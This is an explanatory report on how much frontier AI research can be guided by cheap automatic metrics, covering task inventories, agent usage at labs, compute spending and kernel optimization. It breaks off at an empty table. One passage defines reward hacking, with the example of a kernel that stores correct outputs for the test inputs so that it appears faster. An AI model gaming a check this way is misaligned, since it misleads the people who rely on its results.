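# How much frontier AI research is driven by a cheap automatic metric

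## What is a cheap automatic metric, and why does its share of research matter?

Frontier AI research is work to improve the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies known as frontier labs, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do most of it. Some of the work has a metric, a number that measures how good the work is, which a program can compute in seconds or minutes. Examples are how fast some code runs and how well a small model predicts text. Other work, such as choosing a problem to study or deciding whether to believe a result, has no such metric and depends on people's judgment. The share of work with a metric matters now because AI agents (AI models that work through many steps by themselves, writing and running code) have become very good at raising scores. How much of AI research they can take over depends partly on how much of it consists of raising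 scores.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. To make a kernel faster, an engineer rewrites its code. A test program then runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, compares the outputs and times both. If the new version is correct and faster, the engineer keeps it and tries another change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this form that Anthropic gives every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

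Suppose a new training method improves a small model. Somebody has to decide whether to use it in the next large training run, which the lab can't repeat ten times to be sure. The small experiment is evidence, but the benefit may vanish in a larger model, or the method may clash with other planned changes. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, discussed this kind of work in an interview for Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. His team's experiments inform the people who decide on the large training runs and are meant to reduce uncertainty before the lab commits its chips. Moskovitz puts particular weight on knowing what you can and can't conclude from an experiment. That skill is part of research judgment, or research taste, the ability to decide which problems, experiments and results deserve effort or trust.

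### How a frontier model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text and predicts each next piece from what came before. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve these predictions. Researchers track progress with validation loss, the model's prediction error on text held back from training. In post-training, the lab then trains the model on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks that the model attempts repeatedly with a reward for success. Post-training shapes the model's abilities and behavior, including its skill as an agent.

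All of this uses compute, the field's word for processing work on AI chips. A large run takes so much compute that researchers first test their ideas on small models, comparing versions with and without each change, often at several sizes to see whether the benefit holds as the model grows. Changes that pass these tests go into the large run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents much of AI research as this process of getting an improvement into a core model. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and merge the winning ideas, and a failure at any step can delay the rest. People at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to scale them up.

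Labs can measure the result as a "compute multiplier", a term Anthropic explains in a November 2026 video for investors (extracts published by the software developer Willison, 2026). If a model of a certain ability takes 100 units of compute to train, a 4x multiplier lets the lab train an equally capable model with 25. Improvements that do not interfere with each other multiply, so a 2x and a 4x together make 8x.

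### Four properties

A cheap automatic metric is a measure that a program computes quickly and at low cost, without human judgment, so researchers can check it many times. Whether it can guide research depends on how much each check costs, whether it runs without a human, whether it is precise enough to detect small gains, and how well it reflects what people want.

The time and money needed to test an idea limit how many ideas anyone can try. Timing a kernel takes seconds, but measuring how a pretraining change affects a frontier model can cost millions of dollars in compute. Even an exact result then arrives too late and too rarely to guide a search.

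Human judgment is slow, expensive and often inconsistent. Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and they estimate that experienced researchers identify the preferred proposal 77% of the time. Using a model instead would make the check automatic, but the frontier models they tested identified it only from about 41% of the time, which is no better than chance, to 60%.

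Smaller improvements take more runs to distinguish from chance. Suppose that repeated runs of the same training code vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1%, and that a researcher wants to see a real gain of size *d* at twice the standard error. The old and new code then each need about 8 × (1% / *d*)² runs, which is 8 runs for a gain of 1% and about 90 for a gain of 0.3%. Most improvements to code that experts have already worked on are small, so detecting one can be expensive even when each run is cheap.

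Fidelity is the hardest property to secure, because a program can compute a metric exactly even when the metric measures the wrong thing. Lines of code, for example, are easy to count exactly. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Checking whether a program runs has the same weakness. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that on a benchmark of 102 scientific programming tasks, 92.2% of one AI system's programs ran, but only 32.4% of the tasks succeeded.

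A proxy metric is a cheap metric that stands in for something costly or impossible to measure, and much of frontier research relies on such metrics. The loss of a small model, for example, is a proxy for the quality of a large one. A much looser proxy is the rate at which a paper gathers citations. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in AI models, uses this rate, though its creators suspect that it is a flawed proxy. Loose proxies also leave room for reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a kernel can appear faster because it has stored the right outputs for the test inputs.

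Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a similar list for a slightly different purpose, which is to identify the tasks AI developers can most easily train a model to do. It names five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check has little noise, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei uses "low noise" to mean that the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, which combines precision and fidelity. Separating the two is useful for AI research because repeating a small-model experiment can make its measurement precise to a tenth of a percent without making it a reliable guide to the large model.

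Wei also notes that some claims take far longer to check than to propose. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but testing it on a population takes years. Much the same is true of a new training method. But Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance, as when a programmer writes thorough tests before anyone attempts the solution. Labs can therefore increase the amount of research that has a cheap automatic metric, though deciding what to measure also takes judgment.

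### When a metric allows hill-climbing

Hill-climbing means improving work by repeated small changes and keeping those that raise the score. A cheap metric makes this possible in principle, but the task has to cooperate. A useful working definition has three conditions:

- A reasonable proxy for the final score is cheap to check, as often as one likes.
- The scoring is fine-grained enough for a small improvement to show up.
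- The work is unlikely to reach a point where only a fundamentally different approach will do and a half-working solution has to go in the bin.

A task can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A program can check a formal mathematical proof quickly and with almost no risk of error, but it only returns pass or fail, so a nearly complete proof gets no credit. Breaking the proof into smaller statements allows some partial credit. Kernel work usually meets the conditions on cost and scoring but can fail on backtracking. After an engineer has tuned a kernel, a much faster one may require dividing the work across the chip differently, and its first drafts will be slower than the tuned version. An engineer who keeps only the changes that raise the score will never find the faster kernel. Choosing a training method for a large run fails the cost condition unless the lab accepts a small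 model as a proxy.

The conditions require only a reasonable proxy, not a faithful one. A lab can hill-climb very efficiently on a metric that no longer closely tracks what the lab wants.

### Share of what?

"How much of the research" can mean the share of researchers' time, of compute, or of the resulting progress, and these can differ widely. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers. Sixty spend the year on scored work, meaning research that has a cheap automatic metric. Their checks are short, so they use a tenth of the research compute, and their improvements together halve the compute needed to train a given model. The other forty decide which new methods to back and which surprising results to trust. Testing their candidates takes large runs, which use the other nine tenths of the research compute, and their findings reduce training compute by a further factor of 8. Together, the two groups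 reduce it by a factor of 2 × 8 = 16, or four halvings. Scored work therefore takes 60% of researchers' time and 10% of the research compute, and produces one of the four halvings.

| | Researchers' time | Research compute | Multiplier found | Share of progress (in doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored work | 60% | 10% | 2x | 25% |
| Work without a score | 40% | 90% | 8x | 75% |

If the two multipliers were swapped, scored work would account for 75% of the progress, with the same people and chips. This accounting is still too simple, since the forty researchers may have found their method only because faster kernels let them test more candidates.

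Real figures on a related question, how much of the research AI itself carries out, show a similar gap. Anthropic published its own numbers in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the release, the company sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Its Claude models then graded how automated the work was. As of August, Claude "led" about 26% of it, meaning it could do most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. But AI-driven research used only about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to the company's estimate in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in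 July* (2026). The exact ratio means little because the two measurements cover different periods and may define AI-driven work differently, and neither measures AI's share of progress.

Counts of what agents write are even harder to interpret. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning remains a minimal fraction. But planning takes few words, and one short decision can commit more compute than months' worth of code.

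### What depends on the answer

Anthropic holds that breakthroughs are rare, that most progress is incremental and comes from repeatedly scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that agents can therefore do much of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) respond that much AI research goes beyond improving a fixed metric, and that agents cannot use hill-climbing to choose hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question.

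The disagreement affects how to interpret nearly every test of AI agents as researchers. Most such tests are scored tasks, in which an agent must improve a metric fixed in advance and a program grades the result. Success on scored tasks is strong evidence about how soon AI research will be automated if most frontier research has the same form, and weaker evidence if it does not.

Suppose that agents take over all scored work, using no human time, and that progress needs scored and unscored work in fixed proportions. In the invented lab, where scored work fills 60% of the researchers' time, they can then spend all their time on the other 40%, and the lab gets through 2.5 times as much work. If the share were 90%, it would get through 10 times as much. Progress rises by less, because ideas also need compute to test them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026)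 models progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held constant, 2.5 times the labor then gives about 1.7 times the progress, and 10 times the labor gives about 3.5 times. The exponents are rough and the fixed proportions are a simplification, but in any similar model the forecast depends heavily on the share of time spent on scored work.

The best outside study of a frontier lab so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimates that the lab is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other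 labs are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica thinks it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work.

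## Which tasks at a frontier lab come with a score?

Public evidence about daily work at frontier labs comes mainly from interviews with researchers, a list of research tasks, and figures that the labs publish about themselves. These sources group the work by activity, such as writing code or analyzing results, rather than by whether a program can score the output, so identifying the scored tasks requires judging each activity.

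### What researchers described in 2024

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published one of the earlier detailed inventories of research tasks. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each about their daily work and which parts of it AI might take over. Four had experience developing large language models at frontier labs or in leading open-source projects. The other four worked on post-training methods, model architectures and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The interviews therefore describe AI research in general as much as the work of a frontier lab.

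Participants described a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, builds an experiment to test it, runs the experiment and analyzes the result, which leads to the next hypothesis. They also spent time studying other people's work and communicating. Owen split the building step into three kinds of engineering. Prototype engineering produces the first working version of an experiment. Performance engineering improves something measurable in existing code, such as its speed. Debugging finds and fixes errors.

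Performance engineering is the only activity in this division with a metric in its definition. One participant described writing a first version, making sure it is correct, timing it and looking for what is slow, which is close to how engineers tune kernels. Debugging often has a quick check too, but it only returns pass or fail, depending on whether the program crashes again. Some of the hardest bugs lack even that check. The same participant described code that runs without any error message but produces mathematically wrong results.

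The whole loop can also occur within a single step. A researcher building a prototype may get an unexpected result, guess at its cause, and run a small experiment to test the guess. Hours logged as coding can therefore include a good deal of analysis that no program can score.

All eight participants said that engineering and debugging are important and can take a lot of time. Six stressed that planning is extremely important, though their descriptions suggest that it takes little time of its own. One explained that a project on an uninteresting topic stays uninteresting however well the rest of the work goes.

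The eight participants disagreed about how soon AI would automate their work. Two expected agents to take over many tasks within five years, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. They agreed much more about which tasks were hard to automate. All eight expected automation to center on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

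Owen's participants also disagreed about how much of research consists of well-specified tasks. Owen asked them to imagine an agent that could implement and run well-defined experiments by itself, such as replacing one component of a language model with a more efficient version, training the model a little further and measuring the result. Five participants thought such an agent would speed up AI research significantly, and one of them said it would automate 60% of their working time. Another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months. Anthropic disagrees with Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues about much the same question today.

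Participants also did not think that a metric always makes a task easy. One gave the example of an agent that has to work out how to raise a model's score on some test from 75% to 80%. A program can compute the score, but the agent learns little from it about what to change, and each attempt may require training the model again.

The forecasts are now more out of date than the inventory. The two most optimistic participants expected agents to implement experiments from a researcher's plain-language description by about 2029. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it already had an "automated research intern" that does roughly this. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

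### A list of over sixty tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) provides a much finer inventory. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's closest entry to a frontier AI researcher has only 15 tasks, and the first is so broad that it could cover nearly anything a lab does with software. For the new list, Denain, Kwon and Ho used a literature review and brainstorming to produce over sixty narrower tasks, which they grouped into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. They split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, and took extra care with tasks that need research taste.

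Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly leads, and at 3 it does large pieces under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task while a person supervises, much like the work Anthropic says Claude "led". At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. The three researchers estimated the ratings themselves and call them quite subjective.

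A high rating does not imply that a task has a metric. AI models can draft a competent memo, for example, but no program can reliably score one. They may also fail to improve a kernel, even though a program can time it in seconds. The table below therefore classifies 16 tasks by the kind of score each one has. The phases are Epoch AI's, and the tasks come from its descriptions of them, supplemented with examples from Owen's interviews and from ordinary lab work. The classification is this report's own, and a researcher inside a lab might reasonably place some tasks differently.

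A task counts as "cheap" if it has a cheap automatic metric that measures something close to what the lab wants, and as "proxy" if it has a cheap automatic metric that doesn't. It counts as "costly" if a good measurement exists but takes a large run or a lot of work, and as "none" if the result depends on human judgment.

| Phase | Task | Available check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose what to work on | The project's outcome, much later | None |
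| Decide | Choose whether to scale up a post-training recipe | Test results after the larger run | Costly |
| Decide | Divide chips among teams | Share of chips in use, whoever uses them | None |
| Design | Propose a change to the training method | Loss of a small model trained with the change | Proxy |
| Design | Write an engineering specification | Opinions of the people who build from it | None |
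| Build | Make existing code faster | Running time, with matching outputs | Cheap |
| Build | Write code for a new experiment | Whether it runs and passes tests | Proxy |
| Build | Improve a dataset | Test scores of a small model trained on it | Proxy |
| Run | Catch faults in a training run | Crashes, speed and sudden jumps in loss | Cheap |
| Run | Keep a cluster of chips healthy | Share of chips working, time to recover | Cheap |
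| Run | Keep a released model available | Error rate and response time | Cheap |
| Analyze | Decide whether a result supports the hypothesis | Statistical tests, which only rule out chance | None |
| Analyze | Assess a new model's abilities | Benchmark scores | Proxy |
| Analyze | Judge research from outside the lab | A replication of the main result | Costly |
| Communicate | Summarize the main findings in a memo | Opinions of its readers | None |
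| Communicate | Report the status of a run | Agreement with the run's logs | Cheap |

Five of the 16 tasks have a cheap score. This fraction can't be used to estimate the share of research that has one, because the tasks differ enormously in size and in how much they contribute. Most of the cheap scores are in the run phase, where they measure whether the lab's equipment and software are working. If engineers raise the share of working chips in a cluster from 90% to 98%, researchers get about 9% more compute, which is valuable, but they learn nothing about how to train a better model.

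Even in the run phase, the automatic score covers only part of the job. A program can detect a crash at once, but if the loss rises slowly after two weeks of training, the cause might be bad data, a faulty chip or a harmless fluctuation. Someone has to decide whether to continue or return to an earlier saved version, which would lose days of compute. Epoch AI's description of monitoring runs includes both catching problems and fixing them, and fixing them often requires judgment.

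Code for a new experiment is the hardest case to classify. Tests can confirm that the code runs, and the experiment then produces a valid loss, but if the code implements the idea wrongly, that loss measures a different idea. One of Owen's participants said that when an agent reports that a new architecture failed, the researcher can't tell whether the architecture is bad or the agent made a mistake. A good result can mislead in the same way, although people tend to check good results more carefully before spending money on them.

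Decisions about which project to pursue are hard to score for a different reason. A lab can eventually measure what a project achieved, but it never sees what the same people and chips would have achieved on the project it rejected. A direction that produces a 1.5x compute multiplier looks like a success, even if the rejected one would have produced 3x. More computation does not solve this, because the lab would have to run both projects in full to compare them.

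*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* sorts research in a similar way, using three grades of feedback from Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk. The easiest research to automate is "number-go-up" work with clear metrics. Next comes "normal science", which learns from experiments, and the hardest is conceptual work that depends on thinking alone. The discussion is about AI safety research, but the middle grade fits much of a frontier lab's work well, because experiments produce plenty of numbers and people still have to decide what they mean.

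### How the cost of a check varies with the stage of training

Epoch AI decided not to divide its list by stage into pretraining, post-training and inference (running a finished model), partly because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear in all three. But the stage greatly affects how many resources a check requires.

Checking a change usually takes the least time and compute when a model already exists. An engineer who wants to serve the model with less compute can change the code, confirm that the answers stay the same and measure the saving within minutes. To test elicitation, which means getting better work out of a trained model through prompts, tools and extra thinking time, a researcher runs a benchmark before and after the change and needs compute only to run the model. Efficiency improvements in post-training aim to reach the same benchmark score with less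 training compute. They often take fairly little compute to check as well, because each trial starts from an already pretrained model.

Pretraining is harder to score because a change to it takes effect from the beginning of training. Researchers usually test the change on a small model, which is affordable but not always reliable. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to training language models from Hugging Face, a company that builds open models, reports that promising small-scale results sometimes fail to carry over to larger runs. Only a full-scale run, which can cost millions of dollars, shows for certain whether the change works at that scale.

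Suppose a lab has $10 million to spend on testing ideas. If each test costs $50, the lab can run 200,000 of them, and an agent can try small variations almost without limit. At $5,000 per test, the lab can run 2,000, which is still enough for hill-climbing if someone chooses the candidates carefully. At $5 million per test, it can run only two, so nearly all the work is in deciding what to test, even though the metric may be the same in all three cases (validation loss, for instance).

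This helps explain why people can look at the same lab and disagree about how much of its work comes with a score. Someone who works on inference sees cheap metrics everywhere, while someone choosing the method for the next pretraining run sees a few expensive measurements and many proxies of uncertain value.

### What OpenAI's agents spend their time on

OpenAI has used Epoch AI's list to sort its coding agents' output, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. OpenAI found that by August output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

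Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users used more than $7,000.

Much of the growth is in activities where success is easy to recognize. Staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, where a repaired job visibly starts working again. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has ended them. These reports fit the idea that agents first take over tasks that are quick to check, but the evidence is weak because troubleshooting also involves reading long logs and familiar error messages, which suits language models for other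 reasons.

Agents still need help with longer tasks. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they would take a person and found that success rates generally rose from January to July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That choice is reasonable, but it means the success rates cover the more checkable part of the work and may not apply to the rest.

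These figures count the tokens agents write, so they don't show what share of research agents do or what share has a metric. Planning takes few words, and it would produce no tokens if people did all of it in conversation. An agent that writes ten versions of a program and discards nine produces far more tokens than one that gets it right the first time. The categories also mix scored and unscored work, since "research code" can include both a kernel with a timer and a prototype whose result nobody yet knows how to interpret.

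Agents account for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or about 76%, but they do not necessarily do three quarters of the work. A researcher may run several agents at once, some of which start further agents, and eight hours of failed attempts count as much as eight hours of success. OpenAI warns that research progress will probably not keep pace with such numbers. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

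### How labs divide their compute

A lab spends compute on final training runs, which produce the models it releases, and on earlier experiments, including "derisking runs" that test a plan before the lab commits to it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the final runs' share of this spending at three companies.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
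|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese AI companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each released model from the number of arithmetic operations in its training:

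cost = operations / (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. If training a model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations and each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, training at 25% utilization takes about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $6.7 million. Companies rarely publish their utilization or the price they pay, so Denain and Wu repeated such calculations with many plausible values for both.

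The results are uncertain, especially for MiniMax. Its Hailuo 02 model may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the final runs' share of the company's spending to about 12%. The estimates also cover spending rather than computation. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them more often than in final runs. Even so, final runs account for a minority of spending at all three companies.

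The remaining 77% to 90% of spending pays for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never release. Not all of this is scored work, even though a program computes a loss in nearly every experiment. For example, researchers might train the same design at five sizes to learn whether a method's benefit shrinks as models grow. They use the five losses to judge whether the trend will continue at a sixth size, which they can't afford to test. They aren't trying to lower those losses by repeated small changes.

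The data for frontier labs are also old. Epoch AI still refers to its 2024 estimate of OpenAI's compute split between experiments and final runs. But OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Agents now use part of that compute, and the split may have changed a good deal.

### What data would measure the share

No lab or outside group appears to have published a direct measurement of how much frontier research has a cheap automatic metric. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has the best proposals for collecting related data. It describes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. These are meant to track automation and human oversight, but two of them would supply much of the data needed to estimate the share of research that has such a metric.

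One proposal is to record how researchers spend their time. Software would classify the activity on each researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, analyzing results and reviewing AI output. Companies would then report the average and median share for each category. Chan and colleagues consider this moderately feasible, though employees' privacy is an obvious difficulty. The software would also miss work done away from the screen, such as thinking through an idea on a walk, so it would tend to undercount the work that has no score.

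The other is a breakdown of compute by purpose, including pretraining, post-training, experiments, evaluation, agents working inside the company and service to customers. Labs already track their chips closely to control costs, so they would mainly need to label the jobs consistently, perhaps with an automatic classifier. OpenAI's records are detailed enough that its September account could report that one class of models lost 59.2% of its chip allocation in a single week, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2%. Labs will be reluctant to publish a full breakdown, since it would reveal their strategy to competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the figures confidentially and perhaps release only industry totals.

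A third measure, compute's share of all research spending, is easier to calculate but much less useful here. It can rise because agents have replaced people's work, chips cost more or the lab has started a larger training run. There is little public data even for this measure. Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai but could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

Neither time records nor compute records would give the scored share as they stand, because "writing code" and "experiments" each cover both kinds of work. A lab would need to add one label to every piece of work, stating whether a cheap automatic metric existed before the work began. Let *s* be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not, let *h* be the hours the work took, and let *m* be the compute multiplier of any improvement that came out of it. Then, adding over all the work in a year:

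- scored share of time = Σ *s* × *h* / Σ *h*
- scored share of progress = Σ *s* × log *m* / Σ log *m*

Replacing hours with chip-hours in the first formula gives the share of compute. The second formula counts progress in doublings, as in the earlier example of the invented lab.

The label is easy to record, but measuring the multipliers well means training models, preferably large ones, with and without each improvement, and most labs would rather use that compute on new ideas. It is also hard to assign credit when an agent tunes a method that a researcher chose. Only the tuning has a score, and any division of the gain between the tuning and the choice is partly arbitrary. A lab could at least report a range by crediting the whole gain first to the tuning and then to the choice.

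Agents also make records of human time harder to interpret. Suppose researchers used to spend 60 of every 100 hours on scored work, and agents now do 50 of those 60. The researchers now spend 10 hours on scored work and 40 on everything else, so their time records would show a scored share of 20%, even though scored work still makes up 60% of the research. To avoid this error, a lab has to count the agents' work too, for example by estimating how long a person would have needed for each task. OpenAI already makes such estimates when it sorts its agents' tasks by difficulty.

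## How much of kernel optimization can a timer judge?

Of the tasks classified above, making existing code faster has one of the best metrics, because running time is easy to measure and close to what the lab wants. Kernels are the clearest example. Agents have already sped up kernels that companies use in production, and the results show how much of the work can be judged by timing alone and which decisions people still have to make.

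### What a kernel does

An AI model is a long sequence of operations on grids of numbers called matrices, and a kernel is the program that carries out one of these operations on a chip. The chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from its main memory, so a badly written kernel leaves the arithmetic units idle until data arrives. A good kernel copies small blocks of each matrix, called tiles, into a faster memory beside the arithmetic units and uses each number many times before fetching the next tile.

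Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. If it fetched both numbers for every multiplication, it would read about 137 billion numbers from main memory. If it computes the result in 128 by 128 tiles, it uses each fetched number 128 times and reads only about 1.1 billion. Larger tiles reduce the reading further, but they may not fit in the fast memory, and they divide the work into fewer pieces. Tiles of 512 by 512 make only 64 pieces, so a chip with 132 processing units would leave about half of them idle. The best size depends on the chip, the matrices and whatever else the kernel does, and engineers usually find it by trying different sizes.

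Kernels can also save time by combining operations, which engineers call fusion. If a model multiplies two matrices and then adds a number to every result, separate kernels have to write the intermediate results to main memory and read them back. A fused kernel does the addition before writing anything to main memory, so it writes only once.

These savings matter because a training run repeats the same few operations a huge number of times. A 1% saving on a $100 million run is worth $1 million.

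### The optimization loop

An engineer or agent writes a variant of the kernel and compiles it into instructions for the chip. A test program runs the variant on sample inputs and compares its output with that of a trusted reference version. The outputs can differ by a small tolerance, because chips round numbers and changing the order of calculation changes the rounding. If the variant passes, the program times it over many runs. The engineer or agent keeps it if it is faster than the best version so far.

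Here is an invented session with a tolerance of 0.001:

| Variant | Largest difference from reference | Median time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting kernel | 0 | 100 µs | Starting point |
| Larger tiles | 0.0002 | 82 µs | Keep |
| Fuse the addition that follows | 0.0002 | 64 µs | Keep |
| Still larger tiles | Does not compile, too little fast memory | None | Discard |
| Store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 | 0.03 | 41 µs | Discard |
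| Fetch the next tile during the current calculation | 0.0002 | 50 µs | Keep |

If a kernel takes 10% of each training step, making it twice as fast shortens the step by only 5%. In general, if a part takes a fraction *f* of the total time, making it *s* times as fast saves *f* × (1 − 1/*s*) of the total. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would save only 10%.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves programs, automates this loop. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores code. Language models then propose changes to programs from a database, the evaluator compiles and scores the results, and the best correct programs go back into the database. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) uses a similar loop for kernels on graphics processing units (GPUs), the most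 common AI chips. Along with the speedup, its evaluator returns error logs and hardware details that can show why a variant failed.

Both systems also keep some programs that differ from the current best one. This helps with the problem described earlier, in which an engineer who keeps only faster versions never reaches a better design whose first drafts are slow. It doesn't fully solve it, because a draft must still produce correct output to score well.

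### Results on production code

Google DeepMind has used its AlphaEvolve agent to optimize kernels that train its Gemini models. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel by 23%, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. By the formula above, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. The work took days of automated experiments, whereas experts would have needed weeks.

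Much of this success comes from how the team set up the problem. AlphaEvolve wrote the rule that chooses tile sizes and left the arithmetic alone, so any rule it proposed would give correct results and the search could focus on running time. The team collected matrix sizes from people who used the kernel, ran the search on half of them and tested the final rule on the other half. The team could judge every attempt by timing it, but only because people had already chosen the kernel, limited what the agent could change and gathered realistic inputs.

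Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve on FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. The agent edited code that a compiler had already optimized heavily and made the kernel up to 32.5% faster. These edits could introduce errors, so a program compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

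Other companies report gains of a similar size. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a case in which most of the tested configurations ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast, none ran slower, and development time fell from weeks to hours. Human experts might have thought of fusing the two operations involved, but finding the right tile sizes takes extensive trial and error, which the agent did. Voss (2026) reports in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* that Google's MaxKernel agents made eight production kernels an average of 2.32 times as fast as human-written versions. The average on a suite of 50 test tasks was 1.58 times.

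The same method works beyond single kernels. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The agent also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, which had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Klarna's search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, or about one every five minutes, which is faster than any engineering team could test ideas by hand.

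### What benchmarks add

Kernel benchmarks give agents a fixed set of operations and grade the results with a program. The tasks are hard even with a good timer. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks in June and July 2026. Each task came with a correct but slow or weak starting solution, an expert's solution and a program that scored the agent's work between 0 and 1. The four tasks in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, produced the lowest scores and the largest differences between models.

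Li and colleagues also used the test records to see where agents struggled. One of their measures rewards reaching a high score early, which depends on finding promising directions. Agents averaged 0.37 on the CUDA tasks and 0.74 on puzzles. Once they found an improvement to a kernel, they rarely lost it. Timing the kernels helped agents choose which version to keep, but gave them little help in thinking of the next one. Four tasks are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

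A benchmark score also depends on more than the model. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) point out in *HPCAgent-Bench* that existing code optimization benchmarks fix the chip, the programming model or the harness (the software that lets a model run code and see the results), so they can't isolate what each contributes. In Anthropic's own kernel test, Claude Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190 times with the standard harness and 427 times with an experimental one, according to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

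### Anthropic's recurring speed test

The rise from about 3x to about 52x described earlier comes from a different test, in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small language model. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real training speedups because they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. It considers the comparison between models more informative.

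Even that comparison needed a correction. In June 2026 Anthropic found that the test had run on virtual machines with different processors, which affected the measured times. It fixed the processor type and tested the recent models again, averaging about 30 attempts for each. The table shows selected results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5:

| Model | Earlier result | June 2026 re-run |
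|---|---|---|
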